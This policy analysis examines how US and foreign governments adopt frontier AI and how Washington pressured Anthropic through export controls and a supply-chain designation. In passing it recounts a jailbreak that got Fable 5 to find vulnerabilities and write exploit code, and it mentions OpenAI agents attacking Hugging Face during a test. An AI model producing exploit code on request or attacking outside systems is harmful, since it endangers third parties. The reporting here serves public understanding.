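There are fewer signs of dependence. In June the CDAO moved the policy search functions of GAMECHANGER, an older AI-supported search engine, onto GenAI.mil, beginning with Gemini. Staff who look up a defence policy there now rely on a commercial model for a basic part of their job. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* also describes a memorandum of 5 October in which Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered a trial of AI tools that help officials decide what to classify.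 If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions, the ones that first make a piece of information secret. The department would then find it hard to remove. But the Air Force developed these tools, so the department could come to depend on them without depending on a frontier developer.

### Which models run on classified networks?

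Anthropic was the first of the four contractors to get its models into classified work, through its partnership with Palantir. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer from March, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that American forces were also using it in the war against Iran. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) adds that the military had licensed Anthropic's models in its Venezuela operation. These accounts are better evidence of absorption than log-in counts, although they don't show how far commanders relied on Claude's output.

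At that point Google, OpenAI and xAI were not yet on classified systems. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that had agreed to deploy their products there: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for classified data (Impact Level 6) and top secret data (Impact Level 7). Not all eight companies supply frontier models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Warren pointed out in July that Reflection had yet to release a model to the public.

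Press accounts disagree about how many of the eight companies had systems running. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described them as cleared. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) said it was unclear whether all of them were authorised yet, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. Edwards reported in July that GenAI.mil already hosted products from seven of the companies at both classified levels, but the same article quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, describing higher classification levels as something the platform was "looking at".

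Michael's September statement that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic is better evidence. Unless the Pentagon stopped doing the work, rival models must have been handling much of it by then, though we can't tell from the percentage whose models they were.

The move away from Claude is also the best test so far of whether the military depends on frontier AI. Hegseth excluded Anthropic in early March. If Michael's figure is right, the armed forces replaced most of what Claude did for them in about six months, so they depended more on having a capable model than on Anthropic. Michael told CNBC in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the department now says it wants to avoid being locked in to any vendor. Buying from several companies makes each one replaceable, even as Pentagon staff build more of their work around the technology. The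 military can therefore come to rely more on frontier AI while each developer loses influence over how the military uses its model.

### Intelligence agencies and Mythos

When Anthropic announced its Pentagon contract in July 2025, it said its federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier. The products it offered included Claude Gov, a group of models it makes for government customers. A special model ties the developer to the state more closely than an ordinary subscription does, because the developer is adapting its product to the state's work. But the state is still a customer, since the company decides what to build and may decline to build the next version.

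Claude Mythos is a more revealing case because the Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later offensive operations. If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was using an Anthropic model about three months after the department ordered its personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems.

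MeriTalk reported that 17 former senior national security officials, in a court brief of 20 October, cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of the harm that excluding Anthropic could do. They were asking a federal appeals court to reconsider a ruling against Anthropic, so they had a reason to stress how much the government needed the company. Interest is also weaker evidence than use. Even so, the brief and the NSA reports both suggest that the government finds some models easier to replace than others. Several companies sell models that can draft a memorandum, but if only one has a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, agencies have a strong reason to look for a way round the ban.

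### Civilian agencies

Measured by potential contract value, nearly all federal AI contracting is military. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines 1,743 contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them, and their potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had such a contract. Denford and colleagues think the government is "still in the experimental phase". They count AI of every kind, so the totals greatly overstate frontier AI contracting. They also miss purchases whose descriptions don't mention AI.

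Spending is an especially poor measure of civilian use, because the developers almost gave their products away. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, or GSA (2025), which buys for the whole government, announced that all three branches could buy Anthropic's Claude for $1. The same month it made a deal for a government version of Gemini, and in September it offered Grok at 42 cents per agency. These prices encouraged staff to try the models without committing agencies to keep them. In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

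OpenAI's newest deal is closer to a normal purchase. GSA expected it to start on 1 October 2026 and to give agencies a 50 per cent discount for 27 months, with no minimum order. Agencies pay by the amount of text the models process, so their bills should measure use much better than a count of accounts. They can also stop at any time without owing more, so the length of the deal is weak evidence of dependence.

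The published figures measure access or eligibility, which can grow as soon as a contract is signed, even if no one uses the tools. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and that the new partnership makes about 23 million public-sector workers eligible.

OpenAI gives some examples of government use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used its tools to produce most initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes, down from days or months. Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time it needs to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes, and North Carolina's state treasury also uses the tools. As a supplier, OpenAI has reason to pick its successes, but the examples are specific enough to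 show that health and tax officials use frontier models for routine work. This is a much smaller role than setting interest rates or deciding what a taxpayer owes.

The government's most ambitious civilian plan is a chatbot for America.gov, which Trump ordered on 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the site is to cover online federal services with more than 100,000 users a year. The order excludes tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, and each agency keeps control of its records and its decisions in individual cases. If millions of people came to reach federal services mainly through the chatbot, the government would depend on it in a way that it does not yet depend on any drafting tool. So far the chatbot has only been ordered, and the order's limits suggest that officials want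 AI to direct people to services but not to decide who receives them.

### China and the United Kingdom

Beijing has stronger means of directing its developers than Washington has, but that doesn't establish that Chinese institutions use frontier AI more. The Cairo Review explains China's approach through several official slogans. "AI Plus", the national plan for adopting AI, calls for its use across industry, services, science and government. "Self-reliant and controllable" means less dependence on foreign technology. In military AI, "safe, reliable, controllable" means that the state has final authority over a system but doesn't have to own the company that made it. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. The slogans and the law are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want. But by the standard applied to the Pentagon above, a plan for adoption counts as an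 announcement, not as evidence of how many officials or soldiers use the models.

Even if all purchase records were public, they would not show all Chinese military use, because an army unit could run an open-weight model without buying anything from its developer. The Pentagon has also taken a step toward open models. Michael said in May that its new agreements included open-source providers, which he described as a new effort for the department.

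The United Kingdom has done less to direct developers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives ministers expert knowledge of the models but no authority over the companies. The government also has an agreement with Google to replace old computer systems, such as those used by police forces and health service trusts, and to train public servants in AI, according to Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*. The government has confirmed that Google may not train its models on government data. Britain, like the Pentagon, therefore sets terms as a customer. Its term restricts what the supplier does with the state's data, whereas the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term removes the supplier's restrictions on the state.

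The comparison suggests that a political system has a clearer effect on how a state gets companies to do what it wants than on how much AI its institutions use. Chinese officials can steer a company before a disagreement becomes public, whereas American officials had to bargain publicly with Anthropic and then defend their actions in court. Despite having the weaker means of control, the American military was using a frontier model in real operations by early 2026.

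Britain's political system resembles America's far more than China's, but its government has less influence over frontier developers than either of theirs, largely because the main developers are foreign. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. Where developers are based may matter as much as whether a country is a democracy or a one-party state, but three countries are too few to separate the two causes.

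### Where each institution stands

The table lists the furthest stage the evidence supports for each institution (announcement, access, use or dependence) and its position on a scale from ordinary customer to operator. These placements are judgements, especially for China, where the evidence is more about policy than practice. An institution can be far along in one column but not the other. The Commerce Department, for example, can decide who gets a model without using it.

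| Institution | Furthest stage | Main evidence | Degree of absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, unclassified work | Wide use, early signs of dependence | Over two million users in one week; policy search moved to GenAI.mil | Customer that sets terms |
| Pentagon, classified work | Use in operations; some dependence on the technology, less on any one supplier | Claude in the Iran war; most work since moved to rivals | Customer that sets terms |
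| National Security Agency | Reported use | Press reports about Mythos | Customer, and voluntary tester of new models |
| US Commerce Department | Not a question of use | Licence demand of June 2026 | Gatekeeper |
| US civilian agencies | Access for millions, some use | GSA agreements; OpenAI's examples | Ordinary customer |
| State revenue and treasury offices | Some use | OpenAI's examples from Georgia and North Carolina | Ordinary customer |
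| America.gov | Announcement | Executive order of September 2026 | Planned service |
| Chinese party and state | Announcement of wide adoption | "AI Plus"; registration and other controls on developers | Gatekeeper that also steers developers |
| UK government | Agreement with a supplier; expert testing | Google agreement; AI Security Institute | Customer that sets terms on data |

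## What can a government do to a developer that refuses?

The US government is a small customer of the frontier developers, judging by the sums it has committed directly, so a company that refuses its terms can usually afford to lose the contract. But officials can also investigate the company, restrict whom it may serve, or try to compel it to supply the government. The table lists these powers roughly in order of severity, but omits the supply-chain risk designation, which falls somewhere in the middle.

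| Power | Legal basis | Who decides | Cost to the company | Process the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The government's freedom to choose suppliers | Pentagon acquisition officials | The contract | Negotiation, but no right to a hearing |
| Investigation | Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | The Commission | Legal work, disclosure, perhaps a long-lasting order | A chance to contest demands, and a hearing or trial unless it settles |
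| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | Foreign customers, and in practice perhaps all customers | None beforehand, if the department writes to a single company |
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The President, through departments | The freedom to refuse | Limited grounds for rejecting an order, then the courts |

### The "any lawful use" clause

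In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could go on GenAI.mil only if the company removed all its usage restrictions. Anthropic would also have to let the Pentagon and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Hegseth turned this demand into general policy in the Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026. He made the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for adding the clause to contracts by 8 July. The memorandum neither defines "lawful" nor names anyone outside the department to settle disputes about it. In practice the department's own lawyers would first judge whether a use was lawful, and a supplier that had signed could object only by arguing that the lawyers were wrong about the law.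 Amodei told the Pentagon that this didn't protect Americans enough, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The same memorandum also strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position. Hegseth ordered programme managers to build systems whose components they can replace "at commercial velocity", which makes it easier to drop a supplier. He also ordered officials to make "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI, and to avoid models with ideological "tuning". That criterion concerns how a developer trains its model, so removing a clause from a contract would not affect whether the developer meets it.

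The Pentagon needs no special statute to ask for any of this. The court called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A company that declines loses the contract but keeps its other business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it wanted a different supplier. A company that refuses would lose more business if every agency adopted the same terms. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), a law-firm analysis published that summer, describes contract language, then still a proposal, that would apply the same terms to all AI the government buys.

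### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, links the investigation to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the attack may have given investigators a new subject without having prompted the investigation.

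Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission can demand documents and testimony, but it needs a court's help if a company won't comply. To impose an order, it must reach a settlement or win a case. This makes an investigation slow, and much less dangerous in the short run than losing the right to sell a product. It can still become expensive, as it did in 2019, when Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty after the Commission accused it of violating an earlier privacy settlement.

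A company can deceive customers by breaking a public promise, so the FTC could in principle punish a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. This would give the frameworks some legal force, but also give companies a reason to promise less. The Cato Institute reports that the FTC also intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a possible deceptive practice. Such cases would leave officials far more room for judgement, because people disagree about what counts as bias.

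There is little sign so far that the FTC is punishing anyone for refusing the Pentagon. Its inquiry covers both OpenAI, which reached terms with the Pentagon, and Anthropic, which did not.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its central demand, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

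The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to *License To Model*, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick's stated reason was foreign espionage. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on the letter, reports that he warned of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act to control emerging technologies essential to national security. One expert told Reuters the department had never used that power before. Lutnick also cited a regulation on exports to foreign military intelligence.

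Lutnick did not explain what had made the risk urgent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributed the order to the reported bypass, or jailbreak, of Fable's safeguards.

Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown, but his directive caused the suspension because Anthropic couldn't separate out its foreign users. On 26 June he let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

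### Was it the danger or the refusal?

The government and the company disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but other researchers could easily check them because many of the models are public.

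*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after it refused. He also said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

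Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, placed the emphasis elsewhere in testimony to Congress in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing office (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says researchers from that office tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

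Lutnick's motive matters for the wider question. He may have been using export law, an awkward tool, against a dangerous jailbreak, or he may have been using it to discipline Anthropic for its refusal. Hegseth encouraged the second suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the government ended the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak, which suggests that security concerns were at least part of the reason.

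Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The department therefore obtained tighter safeguards from a company that the Pentagon had pressed to accept looser terms.

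### Is using a model an export?

Export law usually concerns things that cross a border, such as goods, software or technical information. A person in Canada who uses Fable sends it a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not already have that power.

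Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the department's best reply, that access might let a foreign laboratory copy some of the technology through distillation. The laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. The essay finds this argument strained, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover finished programs.

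Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He considers the legal basis plausible. But this argument makes a better case for restricting particular answers than for banning all foreign use, and the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited applies only to a limited set of countries.

Anthropic had almost no chance to raise these points before the order took effect. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without public notice or comment. Kessler said such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies.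 Anyone challenging a letter must therefore generally argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the controls on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted them a week later, which left the legal question open. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but complied and negotiated. It was last valued at more than $900 billion and had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so a long fight with its newest products offline could have cost it far more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

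### A standing threat

The June executive order on voluntary testing let developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that takes part after hearing this is not doing so entirely voluntarily.

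Emil Michael went further in an October interview with The Information, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He claimed that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its jailbroken model. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* presented his remarks as a vow to use such powers against uncooperative companies.

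Michael's statements matter even though he doesn't sign export orders, because he is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group on AI, and is responsible for its relations with developers. He also negotiated with Amodei over Anthropic's limits on military use. A company could reasonably wonder whether "cooperation" means fixing a dangerous flaw or giving the Pentagon the contract it wants. Michael's example concerned a flaw, and he promised urgent action if there were "a real issue". No one has shown that the government has used export controls to obtain a contract term, but a developer negotiating one now has to consider the possibility.

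### Could the government compel a company to supply it?

A company facing a contract demand, an investigation or an export order can still refuse and accept the consequences, but compulsion would take away that choice. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. He did not invoke the Act, and soon afterwards excluded the company as a security risk. The court later remarked that invoking it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

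The Act plainly lets the President put defence orders first. Under section 101, he can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and perform it before its other contracts, if he finds the company capable of performing it. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have delegated these powers to departments, and the Pentagon routinely uses them to get parts and equipment ahead of civilian buyers. It could probably use them to get scarce computing capacity for Claude ahead of Anthropic's commercial customers. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

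It is less clear that the government could order the existing model without the usage restrictions. The Act gives defence contracts priority, but it doesn't expressly let an official rewrite a supplier's conditions. Commerce Department rules ordinarily let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its two limits are such terms, since they had always applied to its work for the Defense Department. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that any supplier could otherwise escape the Act by adding a clause to its contracts.

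An order to retrain Claude would have an even weaker legal basis. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a model trained to do what Anthropic's models refuse to do is arguably a new product. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the President couldn't use it to stop the engineers from resigning. Anthropic could also object on free speech grounds, because training a model involves choices about the content of its answers. The courts have not settled any of this, and a judge might defer to the President in wartime.

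The Pentagon might have gotten most of what it wanted without a retrained model. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each request but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The court found that the company can't enforce its military usage policy by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model. If officials removed the two limits from the contract, the remaining barrier would be Claude's training, which would matter only when the model declined a task.

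### Published rules or official discretion?

The Cato Institute objects that these powers have no clear boundaries. The government has not said which agency decides whether a company has kept its agreements, or what would count as breaking them. It can restrict a model without publishing its reasons. The institute argues that in these conditions even a negotiated promise may result from "jawboning", where officials use informal threats to get what they could not openly order. A future president could use the same powers against a company whose model he considered "too woke".

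This criticism best fits the June export order. The FTC must eventually prove a violation of a statute, and a company can walk away from a contract negotiation, but an is-informed letter takes effect immediately. Lutnick also did not publish the threshold that Fable had supposedly crossed. The institute goes too far in saying that companies cannot go to court. Legion sued over the directive, and Anthropic has sued over other measures, though a judge can do little for a company that gives in before its case is heard.

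Concern about officials' discretion is somewhat bipartisan. At the July hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained of policy made through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Anthropic wants a statute that lets officials block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process.

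Officials have a serious case for keeping some discretion. Anthropic had released Fable only three days before the order, and writing a general rule would have taken far longer than attackers need to exploit a flaw. A fixed threshold can become outdated as models improve, and publishing detailed reasons might show others how to repeat a jailbreak. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Michael thinks companies that ask for regulation may want the government to hold back their rivals.

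The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing but not withholding the reasons afterwards. A statute could let the department suspend a model at once and then require the department to give a judge its reasons within days, in secret where necessary. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change under existing law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a temporary control that applies to every developer's models.

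After the June episode, Anthropic proposed useful criteria for rating a jailbreak: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. A developer has an interest in setting such a standard low, so the government would need to test the ratings itself. But if officials had published even a rough standard before June, Anthropic and its critics could have argued about whether Fable met it.

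## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits had always been in its terms for military users, according to the undisputed facts set out in August 2026 by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Those terms were otherwise looser than the ones for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

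For about two years, the department did not treat the two limits as a danger. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and the department gave the company a contract in July 2025. Lin found no document from before the dispute in which anyone at the department raised a supply-chain concern about Anthropic.

### What each side wanted

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. In surveillance, the company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

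Anthropic's other objections were matters of principle. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and the company told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better models would weaken the technical objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the objection to mass surveillance, because they would make surveillance more effective.

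The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect on it, and the argument was mainly about who had the authority to decide.

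A buyer can still have good reason to object to a clause it doesn't expect to break. People disagree about where intelligence work becomes "mass surveillance", and an officer planning an operation might have to guess how Anthropic would see it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case by pointing to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

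### From negotiation to ultimatum

When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December until 4 March. Lin describes their private negotiations as consistently respectful.

Michael later used two episodes against the company. The first was a meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department could get an exception to one of the limits by calling the company in real time. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael took it as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain". A commander would understandably not want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond the two limits.

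In the second episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The government's records don't include the reason for the executive's concern, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

Meanwhile the argument had become public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, even in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said his department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael each complained in their emails about the publicity.

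Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and didn't suggest that Anthropic's models were unsafe or compromised. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

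### The public break and the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

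The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on 2 March, the next working day. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He wrote that this risk had grown during the talks because the company insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March.

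Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei revised contract language, commenting, "I think we are very close here". A day or two later (the two courts give different dates), the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Each lets him exclude a supplier without the usual process for barring a contractor, but they define the danger differently.

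| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
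| Main safeguard | A written finding that milder measures won't do, explained to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which the Secretary can postpone in an urgent case |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" mattered a great deal. If a developer openly retrained its model to refuse to choose targets, few people would call that subversion, but someone could say the developer had manipulated what the product does.

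Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. It needed two because challenges to notices under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The courts had little experience to draw on. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls the designation under the older law unprecedented, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 Act as rarely used.

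### One win and one loss

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case continues. It blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives of 27 February and the designation under section 3252. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

But on 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this "a resounding victory for military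 readiness" in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The judges had decided only what should happen until the case was resolved, though, and they agreed to hear it quickly.

By then Anthropic had far more supporters in the case than the government did. The docket lists briefs for the company from 149 former judges, former military service secretaries, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Dean Ball, Dwarkesh Patel and Alan Rozenshtein, who have all commented on the government's treatment of Anthropic, also filed or joined briefs supporting the company.

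At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", Rao called it "a fundamental black box", and Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In early June the Pentagon told Anthropic, which had asked it to reconsider, that the exclusion stood. The judges combined the company's second petition with its first.

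Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found for Anthropic on free speech and due process, and held that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. She rejected some claims against individual agencies and a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas's opinion, which Rao joined, held that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

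Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Anthropic had defeated one designation, but the other was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

### Could Anthropic "manipulate" Claude?

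Michael originally feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation. On 17 March he told Lin's court that this was reasonably likely. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

Anthropic had since explained that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that the installed model doesn't change. To alter it, the company must train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. Its remaining theory was that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a future version and that testers might miss it.

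Lin found this far too weak. Many defence suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in that the department said it no longer trusted the company. She read section 3252 as covering covert attacks by hostile parties, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the department change suppliers.

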